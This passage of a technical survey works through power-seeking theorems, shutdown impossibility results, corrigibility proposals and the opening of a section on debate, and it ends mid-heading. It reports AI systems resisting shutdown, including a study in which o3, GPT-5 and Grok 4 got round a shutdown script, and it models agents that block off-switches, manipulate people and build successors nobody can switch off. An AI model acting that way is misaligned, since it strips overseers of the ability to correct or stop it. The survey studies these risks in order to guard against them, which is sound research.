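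*$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* poses a stronger conjecture. It concerns latents that are redundant up to an error ε, in the sense that either observable gives almost as much information about the latent as both together. The conjecture is that some latent of this kind captures everything that any other captures, with errors of at most a small multiple of ε. A commenter sketched a counterexample but left one step unproved. The step can be filled in:

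1. Let X₁ be n fair bits, and let X₂ be a copy in which each bit flips with probability 1%.
2. Each bit of X₁ is a redundant latent with ε = 0.08, because X₂ leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it.
3. The latent that captures everything must therefore contain most of the information in each of the n bits.
4. A bit and its noisy copy have no exact common part, so capturing most of a bit costs an error of at least some fixed r > 0. The pairs are independent, so the total error is at least rn.

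For large n this exceeds any small multiple of ε, and lowering the flip probability extends the counterexample to larger multiples. The conjecture is therefore false as stated. The commenter suggested allowing more error when the observables share more information.

### Open questions

- Does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like structure? This is not yet a statement, because nobody has defined what it is for a program to contain a world model or a search.
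- How many experiments does MAIS-02 require? This is ready after a choice of how weak the causal links may be, and of a specific formula to prove or refute.
- How much of the causal model can an observer recover when the agent's decision affects the environment? This is ready after a choice of a class of diagrams and of what form of answer counts.
- Which transition probabilities does an optimal policy determine when its goals refer only to observations? Cifuentes leaves this open. It is ready after a choice of what form of answer counts, such as an algorithm that decides the question for any given environment.
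- Does the theorem for partially observed worlds survive if slow success counts for less? Cifuentes suspects that it may not. This is ready after a choice of time penalty.
- How much larger must the errors of a natural latent without noise be than those of a noisy one? This is ready after a choice of a specific bound.
- Is there a version of the bounty conjecture that survives the counterexample? This is not yet a statement, because nobody has fixed how the permitted error should grow with the shared information.

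## Power-seeking theorems

Power-seeking theorems identify behaviour that is optimal for most of the goals an agent could have. They assume that nobody knows which goal the agent has, whereas the theorems about world models assume that an observer does.

### The informal claim

Whether somebody wants to cure a disease or make paperclips, it helps to have money, stay alive and keep options open. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that the same is true of AI systems. Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some means would help achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. If power is one of these means, an AI system might resist shutdown or take resources from people, even if its goal includes neither.

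Stating this as a theorem requires definitions of "power" and "a wide range of goals". *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) defines both for Markov decision processes.

### A robot with three end states

Suppose a robot can switch itself off for good or enter a hallway that leads to two rooms, A and B. Each room locks once the robot enters. We know this layout but not the reward for each state.

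The *POWER* of a state s is the average value of the best policy from s onwards, over a probability distribution of reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from s, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, for some γ between 0 and 1. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

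If each reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the switched-off state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. From the hallway, the robot picks the room with the higher reward. The larger of two such numbers averages 2/3, so the hallway has a POWER of 2/3.

POWER depends on the distribution. If only the switched-off state ever gives reward, that state has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore take a reward function and consider its *orbit*, the set of all reward functions made by reassigning its rewards to states. Suppose the end states have rewards of 10, 5 and 0, and the robot maximises its long-run average reward, so rewards in the hallway do not count.

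| Off | Room A | Room B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Switch off |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Switch off |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Stay on |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Stay on |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Stay on |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Stay on |

Staying on is better in four cases, and switching off is better in two. The general theorem compares two branches that share no states, and assumes that swapping some pairs of states turns the smaller branch's long-run options into a subset of the larger branch's. Here, swapping "off" with room A does this.

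1. Take any reward function in the orbit for which the smaller branch is strictly better.
2. Swap the rewards of the paired states. The larger branch now offers everything the smaller one did, and the smaller one offers only what its copy in the larger branch used to offer, which was worse. The larger branch is now strictly better.
3. Two different reward functions are still different after the swap. So at least as many members of the orbit favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one.

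"Most" therefore means at least half of every orbit, not counting ties. The theorem also assumes a patient agent. If rewards are independent and uniform, and the robot discounts future rewards by a factor γ, the probability that staying on is best is 1/2 + γ/6. This falls from 2/3 to 1/2 as γ falls from 1 to 0, where the robot cares only about the next step.

Such a result could easily be true by definition. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner acknowledged that one early result was "a bit tautological" because both sides depended on the same variable. The 2019 paper separates POWER from optimality, and the two can rank actions differently. In one of its examples, an action that leads to a POWER of 3/4 is optimal with probability 1/3, while an alternative that leads to a POWER of 2/3 is optimal with probability 2/3. The rankings can differ because POWER is the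 average value of the best plan, while the probability of being optimal measures only how often an action is best.

### Agents that do not optimise

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that the argument does not require optimal agents. A decision-maker has some parameter θ, such as a reward function, and chooses between two sets of outcomes, A and B. It is *n-retargetable* from A to B if there are n permutations that each turn every θ favouring A into an allowed parameter favouring B, and no two permutations ever produce the same parameter. In every orbit, at least n times as many parameters then favour B as favour A.

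For example, a machine with a dial numbered 1 to 6 might choose A at 1 and B at every other setting. This machine is 5-retargetable, although it does not maximise anything. A machine that chooses A at every setting is not retargetable.

Retargetability tends to increase with ability. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the learning algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room, so no choice of rewards can make it leave. An algorithm that explores better will leave if a sword in another room carries a higher reward than the key in the first room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable in general, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power.

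They also conjecture that, under "rather mild conditions", a decision process that converges to one with this tendency shows the tendency after finitely many steps. This is immediate for a single orbit without ties, since the orbit is finite and every strict preference eventually appears. But there may be no single number of steps that is enough for all orbits. Suppose that after t steps a learner can detect only differences in reward above 1/t, and switches off when it detects none. For every t, some reward functions have only smaller differences, so the learner switches off for their whole orbit.

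### Agents that learned a goal in training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) assumes that a trained agent has learned some reward function, not necessarily the one its designers used. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the set includes both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

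Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new state where it can shut down or continue. They count the reward for shutdown once, while the agent can collect the reward of some other new states repeatedly. Suppose a patient enough agent can revisit n of these states. A goal that favours shutdown must give shutdown more reward than any of them. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward of each of the n states in turn produces n different goals that avoid shutdown. At least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals therefore avoid shutdown, or 90% if n is 9. If training picks a compatible goal at random, the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

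The proof has a gap. It treats a goal as still compatible after the swap, which is guaranteed only if the agent could not have entered the new states during training. Krakovna and Kramar assume the reverse, that the agent cannot get back from the new states to the old ones. A small example shows the difference:

1. With γ = 0.9, a robot in training stays in a room that pays 1 per step. An unused door leads to a new hallway, where the robot can shut down or enter a second room for good.
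2. Suppose the learned goal gives 11 for shutdown and 0 for the hallway and the second room. Staying is worth 9, and leaving to shut down is worth 0.81 × 11, or about 8.9. The goal is compatible with the robot's behaviour.
3. After the swap, the second room pays 11 per step and leaving is worth about 89. A robot with that goal would have left, so the goal is not compatible.
4. Of all the permutations of these four rewards that are compatible, two favour shutdown, one avoids it and one is a tie.

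The theorem holds if we add the missing assumption. That assumption seems reasonable for CoinRun, where the agent cannot move the coin, but it is less reasonable for an agent that could have reached the new situation at any time and chose not to.

### Symmetry, counting and what the agent can see

The theorems require one branch to contain an exact copy of the other, so the result depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the robot can stay in any of three Dreamland states or either of two rooms, and all rewards differ, 60% of permutations of the rewards favour Dreamland. If we believe the count, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless.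 One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad is sympathetic to this reply, but points out that it abandons the counting argument, which treats all states as interchangeable.

The proportion of permutations that favour an option can also differ from the probability that the agent favours it. The two agree if every permutation of the agent's goals is equally likely, for instance because each reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. Turner and colleagues note that designers try to specify good rewards, so some permutations are more likely than others. Thorstad gives the example of a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. This person could not easily have had the two values swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to the options makes more permutations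 favour a crime, but it does not make the person much more likely to commit one.

Limited information can remove the majority in favor of staying on. If the robot cannot tell the doors to A and B apart, staying on gives it an equal chance of ending up in either room. With rewards of 10, 5 and 0, switching off is then better in two permutations, staying on is better in two, and the other two are ties. The majority depends on how many outcomes the agent can deliberately bring about, not on how many could happen.

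### From goals to behaviour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because trying takes time and may fail. Gallow models an agent whose strength of desire for each possible world is drawn independently at random, from a distribution symmetric around an average shared by all worlds. In a one-off decision, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, which agrees with the tie in the example of the unmarked doors.

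If the random numbers follow a normal distribution, a choice among three or more acts is biased towards those that leave less to chance. The spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to √(Σp²), where the p are the probabilities of its possible outcomes. This square root is 1 for a certain outcome and about 0.71 for a fifty-fifty gamble. An act with a wider spread is more likely to come out either best or worst. Gallow also finds biases towards preserving one's desires and towards choices that leave more options later. The last bias fits the robot's count of four to two, since two of its three plans involve staying on. But Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or resources. A disruptive agent, for example, may leave more to chance by surviving than by dying.

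Two further papers question the informal thesis. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, 2025) denies that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* claims that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

Thorstad's other main objection concerns the step from avoiding shutdown to disempowering humanity. Power in the formal sense is the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent could use it for a harmless goal such as saving whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they have not proved this.

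Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a partial defence in reply to Gallow and to Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Tarsney treats an agent's power as the set of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus others, an agent with a randomly generated utility function is more likely to choose it. Survival usually has this property, because a living agent can do nothing and get roughly what it would have got by dying.

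Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict choices that involve trade-offs, as most real choices do. Suppose there are three outcomes. In the first position, the agent rules out one outcome and gets each of the others with probability 1/2. In the second, it picks one outcome to get with probability 3/5 and gets each of the others with probability 1/5. An agent that values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0 has an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 4/5 in the second. An agent that values only one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 has an expected utility of 1/2 in the first and 3/5 in the second. Which position counts as more powerful therefore depends on how easily the agent is satisfied.

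Near-absolute power is an exception. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would do about as well as possible by its own standards, whatever they were. Tarsney concludes that the argument is more predictive for agents with a real chance of such power than for agents surrounded by rivals of similar strength. This seems fair, but it still treats goals as random, and Tarsney does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

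### What would carry over to trained systems

A theorem about trained systems could hold even if some permutations are more likely than others. Suppose each goal that favours shutdown has n swapped versions that avoid it, all of them different, and training produces each version with at least c times the probability of the original. Adding up the probabilities shows that, without ties, the agent avoids shutdown with probability at least cn/(1 + cn). With n = 9 and c = 1/9, that is one half. If training strongly favours goals that accept shutdown, c is close to zero and, for fixed n, so is the bound. The open problem is to prove a lower bound on c, which depends on which solutions training finds.

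It would also have to show that the trained system pursues a goal at all. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which restates the existing theorems as part of an argument about human override, treats it as an open empirical question whether frontier models represent shutdown as a cost. It also cites Turner's own warning that trained policies do not optimise reward.

Experiments have not yet settled whether trained agents avoid shutdown as the theorems predict. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a shutdown script. Three models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got round the script in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 2% or less for o3 and GPT-5 but was still 72% for Grok 4. Researchers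 at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in the three models they tested by explaining how to comply. The models had a task to finish, so confusion about which instruction took priority could explain much of the result. A direct test of the theorems would be to train many agents on permuted rewards and count how many avoid shutdown.

### Open questions

- Do patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents? This is not yet a statement, because the model has no definition of resources or of harm to others.
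- When does gaining power mean taking it from somebody else? Tarsney's definition allows everyone to have absolute power at once, as when friends order a pizza and each would accept any topping the others suggested. This is ready after a choice of a class of games and of how the other agents respond.
- What share of compatible goals avoids shutdown if the agent could have entered the new states during training? This is ready after a choice of a class of environments and a probability distribution over goals.
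- Does the orbit theorem survive if the larger branch contains only an approximate copy of the smaller one? This is ready after a choice of how to measure the difference and of which near-ties to ignore.
- Do the results extend to partially observable environments with infinitely many states? Turner and Tadepalli do not see how to apply their theorem there. This is ready after a choice of which permutations of states to allow.
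- How likely is an agent with random goals to seek power when it will probably fail and failure is costly? Tarsney leaves this open. It is ready after a choice of decision tree and of a distribution over utility functions.
- How much less likely is training to produce a swapped goal than the original? This is not yet a statement, because nobody has defined what it is for a trained network to have one goal and not another.

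## Shutdown impossibility theorems and the preferences that avoid them

If most goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, a designer can look for unusual preferences that do not. The *shutdown problem* is to design a useful agent that lets people switch it off. Several theorems show that familiar assumptions about preferences jointly rule out such an agent, so most proposed solutions drop one of the assumptions.

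### Five conditions and a narrow window

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set five conditions for an agent with a shutdown button:

1. It shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds successors and subagents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

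In this model, the agent acts, observes whether somebody has pressed the button, and acts again. It gets its normal utility if nobody presses the button, and a fixed reward c for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose its work is worth 10 and people will press the button with probability 0.5. The agent can change this probability to 0.1 or 0.9, but doing so lowers its utility by 1 only if it keeps working.

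| Action | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 | 5 + 0.5c |
| Block the button | 0.1 | 8.1 + 0.1c |
| Get the button pressed | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.9c |

The agent leaves the button alone only if c is between 7.75 and 10.25. If manipulation lowers the agent's utility by 0.1 instead of 1, the range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025. The range also shifts with the value of the agent's work. If the agent discovers that its work is worth 20, a c of 10 is too low and it blocks the button. Soares and colleagues prove in general that the agent will give up utility to prevent a press if c is low enough, and to cause one if c is high enough.

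### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that misbehaves. An ordinary AI would try to take control of the detonator, so Armstrong looks for one that is indifferent. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the designer adds a correction to the shutdown reward for each first action a:

f(a) = E[normal utility | no press, a] − E[shutdown utility | press, a].

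The agent now expects the same utility whether or not somebody presses the button, so the value of an action is its expected normal utility given no press. In the example, leaving the button alone is worth 10 and manipulating it is worth 9, so the agent leaves it alone and shuts down when asked. But it plans as if nobody will press the button, which causes two defects.

- Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machinery, and it takes a little extra effort to make the machinery obey shutdown commands. The effort lowers normal utility, and the correction cancels any penalty for machinery that keeps running after a press. The agent therefore never makes the effort, however small.
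- Suppose a coin toss gives the agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button after tails, heads is the only outcome without a press, so building the arm is worth 10. The agent builds it.

Soares and colleagues thought a different kind of counterfactual reasoning might fix the coin problem. The machinery problem is harder because conditions 4 and 5 conflict. Nobody has specified how much of its normal work an agent should give up to keep its successors obedient.

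### Thornley's theorems

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) extends these results to agents that need not maximise expected utility. An agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one.

One theorem shows that an agent that prefers staying on will try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, and an agent that prefers shutdown will try to cause the press. This is because each action amounts to a lottery between staying on and shutting down, and the agent picks the action most likely to lead to the outcome it prefers.

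A further theorem implies that a useful agent will usually have a preference between a short life and a long one. Suppose an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the lives are equally long. If its preferences are also complete and transitive, each short life can tie with at most one long life. At most 6 of the 36 pairings of a short life with a long one are therefore ties, so the agent has a preference in at least 30.

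The last theorem concerns patience, the willingness to accept less now for more later. Let T be a life that continues and S the same life cut short by shutdown.

1. By completeness, the agent likes T at least as much as S, or S at least as much as T.
2. A patient agent prefers some life T⁺ to T, where T⁺ achieves less early on and more later. It also prefers T to some life T⁻, which achieves more early on and less later.
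3. If T is at least as good as S, then T⁺ is better than S. The agent accepts less early on to avoid shutdown.
4. If S is at least as good as T, then S is better than T⁻. The agent accepts less early on to be shut down.

For example, suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and places no value on an extra day without discoveries. It would give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101 tomorrow. More patient agents will give up more to prevent shutdown.

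### Which premise to give up

A designer can be sure that an agent will leave the shutdown button alone only if they are sure that the agent violates at least one premise of these theorems.

- *Backward induction*: the agent predicts what it will do at the next step and judges its present actions accordingly. An agent that violated this could not plan even one step ahead.
- *Better chances*: an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a higher chance of X. Thornley considers this a precondition for sensible action under uncertainty.
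- *Transitivity*, and indifference to moving probability between equally good outcomes. Thornley does not see how violating either would make an agent safe to shut down.
- *Pareto indifference*: two lives are equally good if they achieve the same at every step and end in shutdown at the same time. To violate this, an agent would have to care about something else, such as whether it tampered with the button.
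- *Indifference to attempted manipulation*: the agent cares about the results of tampering but not about the tampering itself. Designers drop this premise when they train an agent to be averse to tampering. Thornley's worry is that the agent may learn to avoid only the methods it met in training, or may find a prize large enough to outweigh the aversion.
- *Option set independence*: the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is available. Armstrong's correction term violates this, with the defects described above.
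- *Patience*: a designer can train an agent to discount the future steeply. It will then pay less to manipulate the button, but it will also be less useful.
- *Completeness*: Thornley's own proposal drops this premise.

### Preferences only between lives of equal length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories*, or POST. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. "Preference" here describes behaviour. The agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference between them if it would choose at random.

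Such an agent has no preference between a long life with 3 facts and a short life with either 4 or 5 facts. But it prefers the short life with 5 facts to the one with 4, so its preferences are incomplete.

Thornley argues that the agent would not decide at random whether to resist shutdown. A competent agent never treats any length as impossible, so it always chooses between lotteries that give some probability to every length. Thornley also assumes that an agent will not give anything up to shift probability between outcomes if it has no preference between them. (Someone who likes every flavour of ice cream equally would not pay to change their chances of getting each one.) It follows that if one option is at least as good as another for every length, and better for some length, the agent chooses it regardless of the probabilities of the lengths. Thornley calls this *Neutrality*.

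Suppose an agent that wants paperclips can allow shutdown or spend a paperclip's worth of effort on resisting it:

| Option | Shutdown after step 1 | Shutdown after step 2 | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90%) | 3 paperclips (10%) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10%) | 2 paperclips (90%) | 1.8 |

An expected-utility maximiser resists. A neutral agent allows shutdown, because 1 is more than 0 and 3 is more than 2.

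Thornley adds further assumptions to derive *Neutrality+*, which covers cases where neither option is better for every length. The agent adds up its expected utility for each length and ignores how likely the lengths are. For example, it might choose between earning $1 now and earning $3 at the next step if it is still running. Over the two possible lengths, the sums are 1 + 1 = 2 and 0 + 3 = 3, so it waits for the $3. The agent acts roughly like a person who is certain that nothing they do affects when they will die.

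An agent of this kind may still resist if survival would be evidence of its own power. Suppose it would expect to make 10 paperclips if it resisted and survived. The sums are then 10 for resisting and 4 for allowing shutdown, so by Neutrality+ it resists. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would make only feeble attempts, such as one that raises its chance of survival from 10% to 10.01%. This depends on the agent's beliefs, which the theorems do not constrain.

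### Successors and other agents

Thornley argues that a neutral agent's successors will usually be neutral, because copying itself is easy and building a different kind of agent would require a training process that people could notice. This argument only concerns how difficult each option is, and the agent's preferences may still favor a successor that isn't neutral. Suppose the agent can give up 1 paperclip to build a successor that makes 5 more after the original has shut down. However long the original runs, the result is 4 more paperclips, so a neutral agent builds the successor and has a reason to build one that nobody can switch off.

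The outcome depends on how we measure the length of an agent's life. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) counts a system as shut down only when its subagents have shut down too. Under this convention, the successor extends the agent's life, and a neutral agent would not accept a loss for that alone.

The same difficulty arises with several independent agents. An agent that is neutral about its own shutdown may still want other paperclip makers to keep running, and could block their shutdown buttons.

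### Money pumps

The usual objection to incomplete preferences is that others can exploit them. Suppose an agent expects a short life with 5 facts. Somebody offers to trade it for a long life with 3 facts, and then to trade that for a short life with 4. The agent has no preference between the options in either trade, so it may accept both and end up with 4 facts when it could have kept 5. An agent that foresaw this might complete its preferences to prevent it, and the theorems would then apply to it.

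Thornley replies that the agent can make a plan and stick to it, for instance by refusing the short life with 4 facts once it has given up the one with 5. Johan Gustafsson and others consider this irrational, because the agent's choice then depends on options that are no longer available. Thornley answers that a designer needs to know only whether an agent can behave this way, and it clearly can. This seems right, but training then has to instil another habit.

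### Training neutral agents

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, train agents to choose at random between lengths. An agent plays the same small grid many times, without remembering earlier rounds. It collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. In round i, its reward is

λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × (value of coins collected) / (most it could have collected in a life of that length).

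Here λ is between 0 and 1, k is the number of possible lengths, and a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length as in the current round. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long life in the first two rounds. In round 3, choosing it again multiplies the reward by 0.9, while choosing the short life multiplies it by 1.11. Because the agent cannot remember its choices, it can vary them only by choosing at random.

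Cullen and colleagues cite a theorem that, in any series of more than one round, every policy with the highest expected reward chooses all lengths equally often and collects as much as it can in each. This is false for long series. Suppose the agent always collects the maximum. A length that it chooses with probability p then contributes

p(1 − (1 − λ)p)^(i−1) · λ^(−(i−1)/k)

to the expected reward in round i. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an even split earns about 107 over 100 rounds, while an 80–20 split earns about 175. The multiplier for a neglected length keeps growing, so it pays to choose that length only occasionally.

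The theorem holds if the number of rounds times (1 − λ) is at most k. The contribution of each length then lies on or below its tangent line at p = 1/k, so no split does better than the even one. The experiments used 32 rounds and λ = 0.9, which doesn't meet this condition, but a direct calculation for two lengths still favours the even split.

Cullen and colleagues trained agents on 976 grids with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 others. The agents collected 74% and 75% of the coin value available for the lengths they chose, scores 11% and 18% higher than those of agents trained with an ordinary coin reward. Their neutrality scores were 0.75 and 0.77, on a scale where an even split between two lengths scores 1 and a constant 78–22 split scores 0.76. A language model trained on written versions of the task collected everything available and scored 0.96 for neutrality.

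These results are good evidence that the training method carries over to new puzzles. They are weaker evidence about resistance to shutdown, because the button is just one of the moves in the puzzle and nobody is trying to switch the agent off. *ShutdownMod* (2026) turns recordings of agents at work into shutdown tests, which would be a more realistic check.

Thorstad objects that neutrality reduces performance too much. Suppose a short life offers a coin worth 2 and a long life offers one worth 4. An ordinary agent gets 4, while a neutral agent averages 3. If the second coin is worth 100, the neutral agent averages 51. The usefulness score does not reflect this loss, because it compares each life only with others of the same length. Neutrality+ allows long-term investments, which answers part of the objection. But a neutral agent would still not spend resources on repairs whose only benefit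 was to keep it running.

### The off-switch game

Another approach makes the agent uncertain about what people want. In the *off-switch game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced, a robot can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to decide whether it may act. Suppose the robot thinks its action is worth 10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the person knows which. On average, acting is worth 2, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 6, since the person stops the robot when the action is bad.

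If the person decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot still waits if e is below 0.4. But if the robot is certain that its action is worth 10, any chance of error makes waiting worse than acting.

Soares and colleagues argue that a robot's uncertainty does not help if its designers made a mistake about what it should learn. Suppose the designers tell it to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it will still resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people.

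In the partially observed version, the robot and the person each see only part of the situation. The robot may have private evidence that its action is good and expect the less informed person to stop it. Garber and colleagues found that giving the person more information, or the robot less, can even make the robot less willing to wait for the person's decision. This can happen because the person learns something from the robot's choice to wait.

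*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines this approach with incomplete preferences. It treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a person, and requires that blocking the switch never be the AI's best option once the person asks for shutdown.

### Ordered utilities

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent five separate utilities. In order of priority, they reward waiting for the person, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The agent maximises a weighted sum, with weights far enough apart that the task can never outweigh the safety terms.

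For example, suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10 and has a weight of 1, while waiting has a weight of 73, truthfulness 42 and caution 41. An agent that acts without waiting loses 146, because its utility for waiting falls from 1 to −1. It can gain at most 84 from truthfulness, 41 from caution and 20 from the task, for a total of 145. It therefore always waits, whatever it and the person can observe.

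Nayebi's single-round theorem also includes the claim that the agent keeps the switch usable, but this claim is true by definition. Nayebi calls the switch functional if pressing it leads to an "off" state, and counts every state that follows a press as "off". If the switch is broken and the agent keeps running after a press, the resulting state therefore still counts as "off", so the utility meant to penalise breaking the switch is always zero. One could fix this by defining the "off" states independently of the press, for instance as those in which the agent can no longer act.

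Further theorems cover utilities learned with small errors, and agents that act over many steps and create copies of themselves. Nayebi acknowledges that the guarantee depends on how accurately the utilities are learned, and describes the remaining problem as ordinary machine learning, a matter of data coverage and generalisation. Thornley's worry about learned aversions applies here too, since a learned utility for truthfulness or caution can fail in situations unlike those in training.

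Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent that an attacker might have modified, whether it will ever violate these safety conditions. For any program, one can build an agent that behaves well while it runs the program and disables its off switch if the program halts. An algorithm that could always predict whether such an agent will disable its switch would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Designers can still build particular agents that they can verify. Nayebi also gives an efficient randomised method of checking agents over a limited number of steps.

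### Agents that want to be shut down

A designer can also accept that the agent will have a preference about shutdown, and make it prefer to be off. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) suggests that such a goal would act as a tripwire, because an AI that learned to escape human control would use this ability to shut itself down. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a possible design with two nested sandboxes. The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is weak enough that any AI close to being dangerous can escape it and reach the shutdown button just outside. An AI that cannot reach the button pursues a secondary goal, such as answering questions.

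Conitzer gives an informal theorem that nobody will ever create a dangerous AI if, for each dangerous level of ability, four things hold at some lower level:

- An AI at that level or above can get out of the inner sandbox.
- People test an AI between the two levels before they build anything stronger.
- That AI immediately gets out and presses the button.
- People then stop building stronger AI.

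The conclusion follows immediately from the assumptions, so the argument depends entirely on them. Conitzer presents them as a list of ways the plan could fail. For example, people might respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox until the AI went back to work. An AI that cannot reach the button might also threaten or manipulate people into pressing it, a danger Soares and colleagues identified in a high shutdown reward.

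### Whether the theorems support arguments about catastrophe

Some people argue that AI could cause an existential catastrophe because we might be unable to switch it off. Thorstad replies that Thornley's theorems do not establish this without further assumptions. The theorems describe an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down. An urgent request would be evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and tampering with the button would now go against a stated wish. An agent that cares about people's wishes would no longer be indifferent to tampering, so it would violate one of the theorems' premises.

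Thornley and Thorstad disagree about how badly training might fail. Thornley studies the shutdown problem to provide a safeguard in case an agent does not share our goals. In the worst case, the agent does not care what we want, so asking it to shut down has no effect. Thorstad replies that an agent can sometimes fail to do what we want and still care enough to stop when somebody warns it of a catastrophe. The theorems do not settle this disagreement, because they take the agent's preferences as given. They are more useful to designers for checking which premise a proposed agent violates.

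### Open questions

- For each λ and each k of at least 2, is there a single number of rounds up to which an even split maximises Cullen and colleagues' reward, and beyond which it never does? This is ready as stated.
- Can one utility function meet all five conditions of Soares and colleagues in their three-step model? This is ready after a choice of how much normal utility an agent should sacrifice to keep its successors obedient.
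- Does a neutral agent build only successors that allow shutdown? This is ready after a choice of how to measure the length of a life when there are successors, and of what each kind of successor costs.
- Suppose each of several agents has preferences only between outcomes in which every agent shuts down at the same time as in the other outcome. Will any of them pay to protect another from shutdown? This is ready after a choice of game and of how the agents predict each other.
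- How much will an agent pay to avoid shutdown if it has learned POST only approximately? By Thornley's definition, an agent that picks the long life 99% of the time still has no preference. This is ready after a choice of how to measure the departure from POST.
- Does Nayebi's theorem hold if the "off" states have an independent definition? This is ready after a choice of that definition and of new weights.
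- Does a shutdown goal ever make an otherwise safe system more dangerous? This is not yet a statement, because Conitzer's argument has no formal definition of a dangerous capability or of a graceful shutdown.
- How much must an agent care about people's wishes to comply with an urgent request? This is not yet a statement, because nobody has defined the degree of concern.

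## Debate as a problem in complexity theory

An off switch is useful only if people can tell when to use it, but an AI system's work may be too complex for them to check. *Debate* is a proposal to have a second AI system look for flaws in the first one's work. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory solving problems requires, provides a way to state the proposal precisely.

### The debate game

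*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game between two AI systems, here called Alice and Bob. Both see a question, give their answers and take turns making short statements. A judge who may know far less than either system then decides who wins.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point, not compare every destination. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows one path through it.

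The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question about people and AI systems. The theorems establish versions of the claim for debaters and judges that are programs.

### What a weak judge can decide

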